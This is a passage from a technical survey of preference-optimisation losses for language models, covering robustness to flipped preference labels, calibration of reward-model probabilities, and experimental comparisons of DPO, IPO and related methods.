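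Liang and colleagues mix the two ends of this range directly. The loss in their method, robust preference optimisation (ROPO), is

[4α/(1 + α)²] · [logistic loss + α · sigmoid loss],

and they use α = 14. It needs no estimate of ε, but α still has to be chosen. The optimum is finite, because the logistic part prevents the forecast from reaching 0 or 1, but σ(z) greatly overstates preferences. With clean labels, a preference of 0.55 produces a forecast of 0.79.

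The next table compares the losses for ε = 0.2. The third column gives σ(z) at the infinite-data optimum for a pair with η = 0.95. The last three columns give the pull towards the recorded choice when the model assigns that choice probability p.

| Loss | Needs ε? | Forecast at η = 0.95 | Pull at p = 0.01 | Pull at p = 0.5 | Pull at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | no | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
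| cDPO | yes | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.30 | −0.19 |
| rDPO | yes | 0.95 | 1.32 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Wang and colleagues | yes | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| ROPO, α = 14 | no | 0.97 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Sigmoid | no | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 |

ROPO's forecast of 0.97 is close to the truth only by coincidence. Without flips, the same pair would get 0.996.

### How the corrections perform

rDPO did best in a test designed around its assumptions. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in reward, labelled the higher-scoring review as preferred, and flipped 40 per cent of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for rDPO, 0.90 for SLiC, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99.

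In the UltraFeedback experiment by Nishimori and colleagues, rDPO received the true flip rate and still did no better than DPO. With 40 per cent of the labels flipped, its win rate was 55.2 per cent, compared with 55.5 per cent for DPO. The second term of rDPO has the wrong sign in their appendix, which would turn the loss into a rescaled cDPO loss. If their code contains the same error, this comparison does not test rDPO.

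Besides changing the loss, ROPO discards the 20 per cent of pairs with the highest loss and adds new pairs built from the model's own responses. An ablation with Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback suggests that the new loss helped more than the filtering, which Liang and colleagues call the most effective part. At 40 per cent flips, changing the loss raised the win rate from 82.7 to 86.3 per cent, filtering then raised it to 88.1, and the new pairs lowered it slightly to 87.7. Without added flips, the new loss alone scored 89.2, below DPO's 90.6, although the DPO figure came from an earlier published model.

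The same study was a weak test of IPO's robustness. Liang and colleagues chose β without added flips and kept it when they flipped labels, so they did not make the adjustment that would cancel the flips for IPO. The effect of the flips also varied widely between models. On Reddit summaries, raising the share of flipped labels from zero to 40 per cent lowered IPO's win rate from 54.2 to 51.6 per cent with Llama-2-7B, but from 62.0 to 45.2 per cent with Mistral-7B.

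Wang and colleagues tuned the hyperparameters of every method they compared. In their experiment with Llama-3.2 3B on Anthropic's dialogues, they used GPT-5 to compare each trained model with the starting model.

| Method | No flips | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4 | 80.4 | 69.8 |
| cDPO | 85.3 | 80.2 | 70.9 |
| IPO | 85.6 | 89.3 | 80.0 |
| rDPO | 88.0 | 89.3 | 84.4 |
| Wang and colleagues | 90.8 | 90.4 | 85.6 |

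Here IPO kept a clear lead over DPO with 40 per cent of labels flipped, and cDPO hardly helped, as the theory predicts. The new loss beat rDPO by only 1.2 points at that rate. IPO and rDPO both scored higher with 20 per cent of labels flipped than with none, so differences of a few points in this table may be due to chance.

### Why short training tolerates noise

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, analyse models that stop training early, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value. Their prompts fall into two groups that require opposite answers, and the model's internal representations of each group cluster around a direction on a sphere. Let d be the number of dimensions, N the number of training pairs and γ a measure of how tightly each group clusters. If the groups are far enough apart, then with high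 probability the model misranks at most a fraction

c · exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ)))

of new pairs, where c is a constant. With d = 4,096, as in Llama-3.1-8B, and γ = 1, the exponent is about −273, so the error is practically zero. The bound holds for flip rates up to one half minus a term of order ((2 + γ)/γ)√(log N/N). Tighter clusters and more data therefore allow more flips. For loosely clustered groups, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors.

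The theorem covers DPO, IPO and SLiC. The choice of loss affects how many steps the guarantee lasts, but not the error bound or the tolerable flip rate. Symmetry helps explain this. Near a margin of zero, each loss is close to a straight line, f(0) + f′(0)z, which is a rescaled unhinged loss. All three therefore behave like symmetric losses early in training, and lose this protection against flipped labels as margins grow. The results of Liang and colleagues fit this account. With 20 per cent of labels flipped, the win rate of a DPO-trained Mistral-7B on Reddit summaries fell from 56.8 per cent after one epoch to 48.6 per cent after three.

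Im and Li tested their predictions by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to say whether a statement fits a given personality trait. The model stayed accurate at higher flip rates for a trait whose two groups of statements had well-separated representations than for one whose groups were closer together. The pattern was similar for all three losses. However, choosing between two fixed answers is much simpler than ranking open-ended responses, and such wide separation may be rare in ordinary preference data.

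### When the flip rate depends on the pair

Annotators probably make more mistakes on some pairs than on others, for example when two responses are long or very similar. If every pair's flip rate is below one half, the majority label is still right for every pair. But IPO's margins no longer all shrink by the same factor, so changing β cannot cancel the effect of the flips. A symmetric loss weights each pair by 1 − 2ε, where ε is that pair's flip rate. This weighting does no harm if the model can fit every preference. Otherwise, it shifts the model's fit towards pairs with cleaner labels.

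Nishimori and colleagues argue that one-sided errors reduce to the standard model, because the order of a pair is arbitrary and randomly swapping the responses evens out the two error rates. This works for an annotator who favours the first response shown, provided the display order is random, but not for their own example of an annotator who favours GPT-4 over an older model regardless of quality. Suppose this annotator never errs when GPT-4's response is better but errs 40 per cent of the time when it is worse. Swapping the responses does not change which pairs have the errors, so a symmetric loss gives the pairs where GPT-4's response is worse one fifth of the weight of the pairs where it is better.

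Im and Li similarly expect their theorem to hold with the average flip rate when rates vary. That can fail if errors are concentrated in one group. For example, suppose two equally common, tightly clustered groups have directions 60 degrees apart. If 20 per cent of labels flip in each group, the model ranks both correctly after the first training steps. If 40 per cent flip in one group and none in the other, the average is still 20 per cent, but the clean group dominates the update and the model misranks nearly all of the noisy group.

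Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, estimate a flip rate for each pair with a logistic regression on the lengths of the responses, how improbable they are under the language model, and their implicit rewards. They use this estimate in the same logarithmic loss as Wang and colleagues. A pair with an estimated rate of one half has no effect on training. Above one half, the gradient reverses and the model learns the opposite of the recorded label. Training alternates between the language model and the regression after an initial period, which lets the language model learn general patterns before it fits individual errors.

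Xu and colleagues prove that their loss has the same minimum as training on clean labels if the estimated flip rates are accurate, and that the regression converges if the preference model is accurate. Each result assumes what the other is meant to supply, and the labels can only be used to estimate η̃. If a pair has a small reward margin, its annotators could have been careless or could really disagree. More labels of the same kind would make the estimate of η̃ more precise but would not separate these explanations, so a developer would also need some labels of known accuracy, such as careful second judgements by the same annotators.

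## Calibration of the learned preference probabilities

A model is calibrated if, among the pairs to which it gives a probability p, the first response wins a fraction p of the time. If mistakes flip 20 per cent of labels, a flexible model trained with a strictly proper rule forecasts 0.77 on pairs where η is 0.95. That forecast matches how often the labels favour the first response, so testing the model on more labels of the same kind would not reveal the difference from η.

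Calibration is a weaker requirement than recovering η on every pair. If a model forecasts 0.7 for two equally common kinds of pair whose true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, it is calibrated but wrong about both. But developers can check calibration with one label per pair, because the check pools pairs with similar forecasts.

"Calibration" has other meanings in this field. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) note in *Calibrated Preference Learning* that research on RLHF also uses it for a language model's confidence in its answers, where 80 per cent of the answers given with 80 per cent confidence should be right. "Classification-calibrated", the usual term for ranking-consistent losses, concerns only the sign of the margin. In *Cal-DPO* (2024), calibration means matching the model's implicit rewards to the true rewards.

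### Reading a probability from a margin

Converting a margin into a probability requires the inverse of the training loss's link. This is σ(z) for DPO and the Savage loss, and (1 + z)/2, cut off at 0 and 1, for IPO. Applying σ to every method's margins is an easy mistake, and the table shows its result for models at their infinite-data optimum.

| True η | IPO margin | (1 + z)/2 | σ of the IPO margin | σ of the hinge margin |
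|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.505 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Converting margins to probabilities with the sigmoid σ makes even a perfect IPO model look badly underconfident. A model trained with the hinge loss assigns the same probability to a pair that splits annotators almost evenly and to one on which they nearly all agree. Replacing σ with another function would not fix the hinge model, because hinge margins, like those of symmetric losses, do not contain information about how many annotators agree.

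Some software records the margin as ρ, the difference of log-probability ratios, which has to be multiplied by β before the sigmoid σ converts it to a probability. With β = 0.1, a DPO forecast of 0.7 corresponds to ρ = 8.5, but leaving out β would give σ(8.5) = 0.9998. For IPO in its original notation, the multiplier is 2τ.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) explains that a single reward, such as 3, does not correspond to any probability that a response is good, because only differences between rewards matter.

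### Murphy's decomposition of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, one of which measures calibration. Group the pairs by forecast, so that n_k of the N pairs have forecast p_k, and let o_k be the fraction of these in which the first response wins. If ō is the fraction over all pairs, then

Brier score = Σ (n_k/N)(p_k − o_k)² − Σ (n_k/N)(o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

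The first term, reliability, is zero for a calibrated model. The second, resolution, is large when the model separates pairs with different outcomes, and it lowers the score. The third, uncertainty, depends only on the data. The order of a preference pair is arbitrary, so an evaluator can count each pair in both orders, which makes ō one half and the uncertainty 0.25.

Suppose a reward model gives its favoured response a probability of 0.9 on half the pairs and 0.6 on the other half, and annotators choose that response 80 and 60 per cent of the time. The reliability is ½(0.1² + 0²) = 0.005 and the resolution is ½(0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.05. The Brier score is therefore 0.005 − 0.05 + 0.25 = 0.205.

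Scores under other proper rules decompose in the same way, with each rule's excess loss replacing the squared differences. Under the logarithmic rule, the reliability term in this example is 0.022.

### Expected calibration error

Most studies of reward models instead report the expected calibration error (ECE). The evaluator sorts forecasts into bins, often ten of equal width, and averages the absolute gap between the mean forecast and the observed frequency:

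ECE = Σ (n_k/N) |p_k − o_k|,

where k now runs over the bins. The next table gives both measures for four models that face the pairs in the example. The last three all rank 70 per cent of pairs as the annotator did.

| Forecasts for the favoured response | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every pair | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0 |
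| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.005 | 0.050 | 0.205 | 0.050 |
| 0.99 and 0.9 | 0.063 | 0.050 | 0.263 | 0.245 |

The first row shows the best-known weakness of ECE. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model that always returns the average has an ECE of zero, even though it cannot distinguish one pair from another. In a toy task in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), a language model trained with a logarithmic confidence reward almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, so its ECE and accuracy were both 0.

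ECE can also jump when forecasts barely change. Suppose a model forecasts 0.5 on pairs where annotators always agree. If its forecasts for the preferred responses rise to 0.501, and a bin boundary lies at 0.5, ECE goes from 0 to 0.499, even though the model has improved slightly. Even a perfectly calibrated model has an expected ECE of about 0.03 on 1,000 pairs spread evenly over ten bins, because of chance alone.

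Preference datasets usually list the preferred response first. If an evaluator keeps that order, the first response is the preferred one in every comparison, so the observed frequency is 1 in every bin. The ECE is then the average of 1 − p, where p is the predicted probability that the first response is preferred, so the most overconfident model gets the lowest ECE. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares reward models that estimate their own uncertainty, avoids this by including every comparison in both orders.

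### When a proper loss gives calibration

Minimising a strictly proper loss does not guarantee a calibrated model when the model cannot reach the true probabilities, as Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) show in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* People may expect this guarantee because the true probabilities are calibrated and minimise any such loss, and the paper finds this belief in the user guide of scikit-learn, a popular software library.

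Their counterexample also works for preferences. Let x be the difference in measured quality between two responses, ranging from −3 to 3. Half the pairs have x between −1 and 1, and annotators split evenly on those. They always prefer the first response when x is above 1 and the second when x is below −1. The best logistic model with margin ax has a ≈ 1.45, so its forecast rises from 0.19 to 0.81 as x goes from −1 to 1, while the true probability stays at 0.5. A constant forecast of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but have a higher loss.

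Changing the scoring rule does not necessarily improve calibration. In the misspecified citation model, annotators prefer the first response 80 per cent of the time in both kinds of pair, but the logarithmic rule produces forecasts of 0.64 and 0.85. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.105 for the logarithmic rule, 0.103 for the exponential rule, 0.107 for the spherical rule and 0.113 for the Brier rule. The choice of rule determines which pairs have the larger error, but hardly changes the average error.

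Błasiok and colleagues identify a condition that guarantees calibration. For any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function κ lowers its expected loss by replacing every forecast p with κ(p). If the first response wins 80 per cent of the pairs with a forecast of 0.64, changing 0.64 to 0.8 lowers the loss. If the frequency already equals the forecast, no change lowers the loss, because the loss is proper. A model can meet this condition even if its loss is far above the lowest possible.

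They also prove a version for smooth adjustments, whose change to the forecast varies no faster than the forecast itself, because a network cannot make every adjustment. They measure miscalibration by the largest average value of (y − p)h(p), where y is the outcome, p is the forecast, and h is any function that stays between −1 and 1 and has a slope of at most 1. Unlike ECE, this smooth calibration error does not jump when the forecasts change slightly. If the best smooth adjustment lowers the squared loss by g, the error lies between g/2 and √g. For example, if no smooth adjustment can lower a model's loss by more than 0.0004, its error is at most 0.02. For the logarithmic loss, they adjust the margin instead of the forecast and obtain similar bounds.

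One suggested explanation for why many large networks are well calibrated is that training has probably already made any smooth adjustment to their predicted probabilities that would noticeably lower the loss, since a few extra layers could carry it out.

The explanation fits reward models less well, because an extra layer adjusts the reward of each response rather than the margin between two. In the earlier mix of Bradley-Terry and random annotators, 69 per cent prefer A to B, 69 per cent prefer B to C and 74 per cent prefer A to C. If the three pairs are equally common, the best reward function under the logarithmic rule gives probabilities of 0.65, 0.65 and 0.78. Changing 0.65 to 0.69 and 0.78 to 0.74 would lower the loss, but no reward function can do this, because A's margin over C must equal the sum of the other two margins. A developer can still correct the probabilities after training,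 but they will no longer correspond to a single reward per response.

### Overconfidence and temperature scaling

The condition is about the loss on new pairs, while training lowers the loss on the training pairs. Błasiok and colleagues use this difference to explain why earlier image classifiers were poorly calibrated. Those networks fitted small datasets completely, whereas current ones are trained on so much data that their training and test losses are nearly equal. Preference training for several epochs with one label per pair is closer to the earlier case.

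Under the logistic link, margins keep growing after the model ranks every training pair correctly, and its forecasts are just as extreme for the new pairs it ranks wrongly. In the earlier small-step example with one label, the forecast at t = 100 is 0.99 for DPO and 0.94 for the Savage loss, which is the Brier rule under the logistic link. The Brier rule is less overconfident here only because its margin grows more slowly, and stopping DPO at t = 19 would also give 0.94. IPO's margin stops at 1, but under the linear link that is a forecast of 1.

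The usual repair is temperature scaling, which divides every margin by a constant T chosen to minimise the logarithmic loss on held-out pairs. A T above 1 moves all forecasts towards one half without changing which response the model favours. For the model in the last row of the table, the best T is about 3.7, which changes the forecasts from 0.99 and 0.9 to 0.78 and 0.65 and lowers the ECE from 0.245 to 0.03. Some error remains because the best T is 3.3 for the first forecast and 5.4 for the second. Isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve, could correct both but needs more data.

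In a direct method, temperature scaling changes only the forecasts. The language model's own probabilities stay as they were.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) objects that the method treats each label as certain, even where people disagree. For preferences, whether this matters depends on how the label was produced. If it is the choice of one randomly drawn annotator, the expected loss is still lowest when the forecast equals η. A majority vote changes the best forecast to the probability that most annotators favour the first response. With η = 0.7 and five annotators, a model calibrated to majority labels therefore forecasts 0.84 instead of 0.7. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) observes that preference datasets typically reduce several votes to a majority label.

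### Measurements on reward models

*RewardUQ* used the logistic loss to train four kinds of reward model on Qwen3 language models. One was a DPO model whose log-probability ratios served as rewards. After training on about 62,000 UltraFeedback pairs, the versions with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters had an ECE below 0.1 on RewardBench, a standard test set, and the DPO version was about as well calibrated as the others. The smaller models' forecasts clustered around 0.5, and their few confident forecasts were slightly too extreme.

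These figures probably overstate how well calibrated reward models are in general, because the researchers excluded training settings with an ECE above 0.05 on validation data.

Thies and colleagues examined the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench2 leaderboard, where each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones. Models with lower expected calibration error tended to be more accurate. This correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instructions. This evaluation tests whether reward gaps predict correctness, which can differ from annotators' preferences.

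Their formula also has a problem. It divides each response's reward by the sum of the four rewards, but Bradley-Terry requires the exponentials of the rewards. With exponentials, rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0 give the first response a probability of 0.53, and adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it. The printed formula gives 0.5, which falls to 0.27 after the same addition. If the code follows the formula, the reported ECE depends on an arbitrary additive constant in each model's rewards.

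*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports larger differences on RewardBench. The ECE was 26.7 per cent for a baseline 32-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, 10.6 per cent for the paper's probabilistic reward model of the same size, and 5.2 per cent after a further kind of tuning. But the test compared the models' probabilities that a response was bad, normal or good with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked, so it did not measure preference probabilities. The models also differ in more than their loss.

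Halpern and colleagues come closest to testing the Brier rule. They train on the fraction of annotators who chose each response and minimise the squared difference between that fraction and σ(z), which is the Brier rule with the logistic link. They chose this loss for convenience and note that a logarithmic loss would also work.

Their forecast, however, is the weighted share of reward functions that rank the first response higher, rather than a number derived from a margin. They train up to eight of these functions, each on the errors left by the previous ones. The four datasets differ in how much annotators agree, with an average majority of 63 per cent in MultiPref, 74 in HelpSteer2, 76 in PersonalLLM and 84 in a set of Reddit summaries. PersonalLLM's annotators are themselves reward models. On all four datasets, two to four functions based on Llama-3-8B matched the annotators' vote shares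 on new prompts better than any single voting function could.

A single voting function is a weak baseline because it can forecast only 0 or 1. On a pair with η = 0.7, its squared error is at least 0.09, while an ordinary reward model with a margin of 0.85 has almost no error, because its link function converts that margin to a probability of about 0.7. The experiment therefore does not show that the ensemble is better calibrated than a single reward model whose margins are converted to probabilities in this way.

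None of these studies compares the logarithmic and Brier rules under the same link, and a literature search found no such comparison of calibration on preference data. The closest evidence comes from a different task, in which language models were trained to forecast events under five different scoring rules.

### From preferences to confidence in answers

A preference loss can also distort a language model's confidence in its answers. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO fits the probability that annotators prefer one answer to another, not the probability that the model produces an answer, and that it pushes the model's answer probabilities towards overconfidence.

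A DPO model can learn the preference probabilities perfectly and still be overconfident in its answers. Suppose that on some group of two-answer questions, a model initially gives one answer a probability of 0.6, and that answer is right 60 per cent of the time. Annotators cannot check the facts but prefer that answer 70 per cent of the time. With β = 0.1, learning this preference probability exactly through DPO multiplies the answer's odds by about 4,800, which raises its probability to 0.9999 even though it is still right only 60 per cent of the time. With β = 1, the probability would rise only to 0.78. Replacing DPO's logarithmic rule with the Brier rule would not change either figure, because the optimum depends on the link function and β.

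*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) adds a calibration term to DPO to counter overconfidence. On two general benchmarks, the resulting Mistral-7B model performed about as well as the original DPO model.

### Effects of miscalibrated margins

Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of the rewards. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes N responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Applying any increasing function to the rewards leaves that choice unchanged, so temperature scaling makes no difference. Halpern and colleagues define calibration through votes partly because they expect the order of rewards to have the most influence on the final language model.

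Reinforcement learning also uses the size of the reward gaps. At its optimum, a gap of 1 with β = 0.5 multiplies the odds of the better response by e², or about 7.4. If the reward model overconfidently assigns a gap of 3, the factor is e⁶, or about 400. When all gaps are too large by the same factor, multiplying β by that factor cancels the error, so a developer who tunes β may correct it without noticing. If only some gaps are too large, no single value of β gives the right odds for all of them.

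Good calibration on a test set may also not hold during reinforcement learning, because training steers the language model towards responses unlike those in the test set. Neither Thies and colleagues nor *RewardUQ* measured how calibration affects the language model trained on the rewards.

Decisions that use a threshold require probabilities that are accurate near it. A developer who replaces a response only when the model predicts that at least 80 per cent of annotators prefer the new one will replace too many if the model is overconfident. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* recommends learning calibrated probabilities first and applying the costs of different mistakes afterwards, because those costs may change. It makes an exception when people would find it hard to apply the right threshold themselves.

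Averaging reward models' margins is also sensitive to their scale. Suppose one model scores A above B by a margin of 4, and two others score B above A by margins of 1. The average margin is 0.67 in favour of A. If the first model is overconfident and temperature scaling reduces its margin to 1, the average becomes 0.33 in favour of B. The same problem arises when a developer adds a reward for helpfulness to one for safety.

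*RewardUQ* describes another problem with averages. If one reward model gives two responses 5 and 4, and another gives them 1 and 0, the models agree completely about the pair, since both score the first response one point higher. But the standard deviation of each response's reward is 2.8, which a developer could mistake for serious disagreement. *RewardUQ* addresses this by adding a penalty during training that keeps each model's rewards centred on zero.

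*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) applies temperature scaling before combining comparisons. To rate language models, it has an AI judge score their responses. It then uses human choices to fit one constant that converts a difference in scores into a preference probability. It fits Bradley-Terry ratings to these probabilities instead of to wins and losses, so a narrow win affects the ratings less than a clear one. To keep the test fair, it rates each model without using human choices from comparisons that involve that model.

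## Comparisons of preference losses on language models

Most experiments that compare preference losses measure what the trained model writes, not the probabilities it gives to preferences. They usually report the win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge (now nearly always another model) prefers the trained model's response to a competitor's. Experimenters often change more than the loss, such as β, the treatment of response length or the use of a reference model.

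### Six losses on one summarisation task

Tang and colleagues ran an early controlled comparison of the logistic, Savage, exponential, squared, truncated quadratic and hinge losses. They took a public dataset of summaries with human preference labels and trained an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5 language model to predict which of two summaries people prefer. They used this model to relabel the whole dataset and later as the judge, so the training labels and the evaluation came from the same source. The models trained with the six losses were much smaller, with 110 million parameters according to one part of the appendix, although another part lists the same size class at 700 million.

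For each loss, β varied over several orders of magnitude, and training ran for 20,000 steps at two learning rates. Every 2,000 steps, the model was tested against a fixed opponent on 256 prompts. The reference model and the treatment of length were the same throughout.

With all six losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. The peak win rates were similar and occurred at similar KL divergences. The exponential loss did slightly better than the others, but Tang and colleagues doubt that the difference is statistically significant.

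The squared and truncated quadratic losses performed best with β near 1, and most of the others with β near 10. At large values of β, the two squared losses also kept the model closer to its reference than the other losses did at the same β. If the experiment had used one β for all six losses, the ranking would have depended on which losses that value suited.

In the experiment, the logistic and Savage losses, which share a link but use different scoring rules, had similar peaks, similar best values of β and similar KL divergences at a given β. The squared and truncated quadratic losses, which differ only for margins above 1 or below −1, also behaved alike. By contrast, the Savage and squared losses both use the Brier rule but have different links, and their best values of β differed by a factor of about ten. The link therefore predicted the best β, while the scoring rule made no visible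 difference.

The Savage loss starts with half the slope of the logistic loss, but this difference in scale is unlikely to have distorted the comparison between them. Tang and colleagues trained their language models with Adafactor, an optimiser that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients, so multiplying the loss by a constant has almost no effect.

The slope and curvature of the exponential loss at the reference model predict the same best β as for the squared loss, but the exponential loss performed best at a higher β, as the logistic loss did. The tails of the loss must therefore also affect which β works best.

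These results show that the curves have the same general shape, but they can't rule out moderate differences. With 256 prompts, a win rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of about 3 points, so two checkpoints need to differ by about 9 points for the gap to be unlikely to arise by chance. Pooling many checkpoints makes the overall shape clearer, but Tang and colleagues do not say how many training runs they did per setting.

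They also trained models on the original human labels and used PaLM 2, a larger Google model, to judge 2,000 summaries. All six losses did best with β between 0.1 and 1, and they were about equally good when compared at β = 0.1. For most losses, the best β was lower than in the main experiment, possibly because human labels are noisier than those of a single model. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) writes DPO's β as λ/s, where λ is the strength of the KL penalty and s is the amount of randomness in people's choices. For a given penalty, noisier labels therefore require a smaller β. However, the judge and the opponent also differed between the two experiments.

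### Eight methods under one protocol

Newer preference methods differ from DPO in more than their loss, which makes published comparisons hard to interpret. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) tested eight methods with the same procedure. Two of them, ORPO and ASFT, normally combine supervised fine-tuning and preference training in one stage and have no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues gave them a separate fine-tuning stage and added a β, so every method started from the same fine-tuned model and had a comparable setting to tune.

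Most methods were tuned over at least six values of β and three or four learning rates. The tuning was not perfectly equal, since SimPO had only one learning rate in the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model. The main dataset was UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 preference pairs, and the whole study took 651 GPU-days.

Four of the methods are pairwise, meaning that their loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores:

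- DPO and IPO score a response by its log-probability ratio to the reference model.
- SimPO uses the average log-probability per token, has no reference model, and subtracts a fixed offset from the margin.
- ORPO uses the log-odds of the response's length-averaged probability, also without a reference model.

The other four (APO-Zero, NCA, Cal-DPO and ASFT) are pointwise. They include separate terms that push the preferred response's score up and the rejected one's down.

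The table gives each method's best result. Llama 3.2 3B wrote the summaries, and GPT-4o compared 500 of them with reference summaries. AlpacaEval 2 tests how well a model follows general instructions, and the win rate here corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. The mathematics column gives Qwen2.5-14B's average percentage of correct answers on six benchmarks.

| Method | Type | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Mathematics, 14B |
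|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 32.8 |
| IPO | pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| NCA | pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 31.0 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 30.8 |

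DPO and IPO differ in scoring rule and link, but use the same reference model and treat length the same way. Their results are never more than 1.4 points apart, and neither is consistently better. The standard errors on AlpacaEval 2 are about 0.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter models, so even the largest gap could be due to chance. The mathematics results are averages over four random seeds, but these must be seeds for generating answers, not for training, because the untrained base model's results also vary between them.

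Choosing each method's best setting by its score on the test itself adds more noise. ORPO has the highest AlpacaEval 2 score among the 8-billion-parameter models, but when the scores of each method's three best settings are averaged, ORPO ranks last among the pairwise methods with 25.7. IPO then leads with 27.1, and DPO scores 26.2.

The difference between pairwise and pointwise methods remained after tuning. On AlpacaEval 2, the pairwise methods scored an average of 5.1 points higher than the pointwise methods at 8 billion parameters. Of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, this split gave the largest gap. The same pattern appeared with Mistral 7B and in mathematics with the 14-billion-parameter model, but not on the easy summarisation task, where most methods won over 90 per cent of comparisons.

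ORPO and ASFT show most clearly that this gap does not come from the scoring rule. Let s be β times a response's log-odds. If annotators prefer A to B, the two losses are

ORPO: −log σ(s(A) − s(B))

ASFT: −log σ(s(A)) − log σ(−s(B)).

ORPO and the loss it is compared with both use the logarithmic rule, the logistic link and length-averaged probabilities, and neither uses a reference model. But ORPO scored 7.4 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 at 8 billion parameters, a difference more than five times the gap between DPO and IPO.

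Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of the model's capacity on adjusting the average score for each prompt. Adding the same number to the scores of both responses to a prompt changes a pointwise loss but not a pairwise one. They tested networks with one to eight hidden units, using artificial data and 1,000 random seeds. When some prompts had higher scores overall, pairwise losses had a clear advantage in networks with three hidden units. The advantage disappeared in networks with more than four, which had enough capacity to both rank the responses and adjust the averages. When prompts did not differ in this way, all the losses produced equally accurate networks.

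They conclude that how a method scores a response matters less than whether the method is pairwise, but one of their results limits this conclusion. They tested a version of DPO that replaces its usual KL penalty with the forward KL divergence, which measures the distance between the two models in the opposite direction. This version kept the logarithmic rule and logistic link but scored only 28.4 per cent in mathematics at 14 billion parameters, below DPO's 32.8 and all four pointwise methods in the table. An unsuitable score can therefore do more harm than a pointwise loss, although the forward-KL version was tuned less at this size, with only one learning rate.

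### How much depends on β

Tuning β had a much larger effect than changing the loss. With β fixed at 1, ASFT's win rate on summaries was 43.4 points lower than with its best β, and ORPO's was 7.0 points lower. On AlpacaEval 2 with the 8-billion-parameter model, the drops were 8.3 points for ASFT and 3.5 for ORPO.

DPO's best β was usually higher than IPO's, as in Tang and colleagues' experiment. Gorbatovski and colleagues use IPO's original notation, so their β values for IPO need doubling. After doubling, DPO's best β was between 1 and 5 times IPO's across six combinations of model and dataset. The approximation near the reference model predicts a ratio of 2. Neighbouring values in the search were often a factor of two to five apart, so the results are consistent with this but cannot confirm it.

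Some of the best values were also very small. For the 8-billion-parameter model, DPO did best with β = 0.003, so a margin of 1 requires the difference of log-probability ratios to reach 333. Training lasted only one pass through the data, or about 480 steps, so it probably left many margins below 1, where DPO's loss is almost a rescaled version of IPO's. If so, tuning made the two methods similar partly by choosing settings that give their losses nearly the same shape.

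Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Insights into Alignment*, compared DPO, IPO, KTO and CPO on 13 benchmarks using Mistral 7B and UltraFeedback. Gorbatovski and colleagues point out that the study kept β fixed. Even so, DPO and IPO scored almost the same on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 59.88 and 59.87 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. Without that stage, they scored 63.14 and 62.44 per cent, but both performed poorly in a test of conversation, while KTO and CPO did about as well as usual. KTO and CPO change more than the scoring rule. KTO uses single responses labelled good or bad instead of pairs, and CPO removes the reference model and adds a supervised term.

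### Similar peaks, different sensitivity

A method's best result may be of little use to a developer who can do only a few training runs. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore looked at the whole range of results from a hyperparameter search that took about 86,000 GPU-hours. They trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on one safety and helpfulness dataset and tested it on prompts from another, with a separate reward model as the judge.

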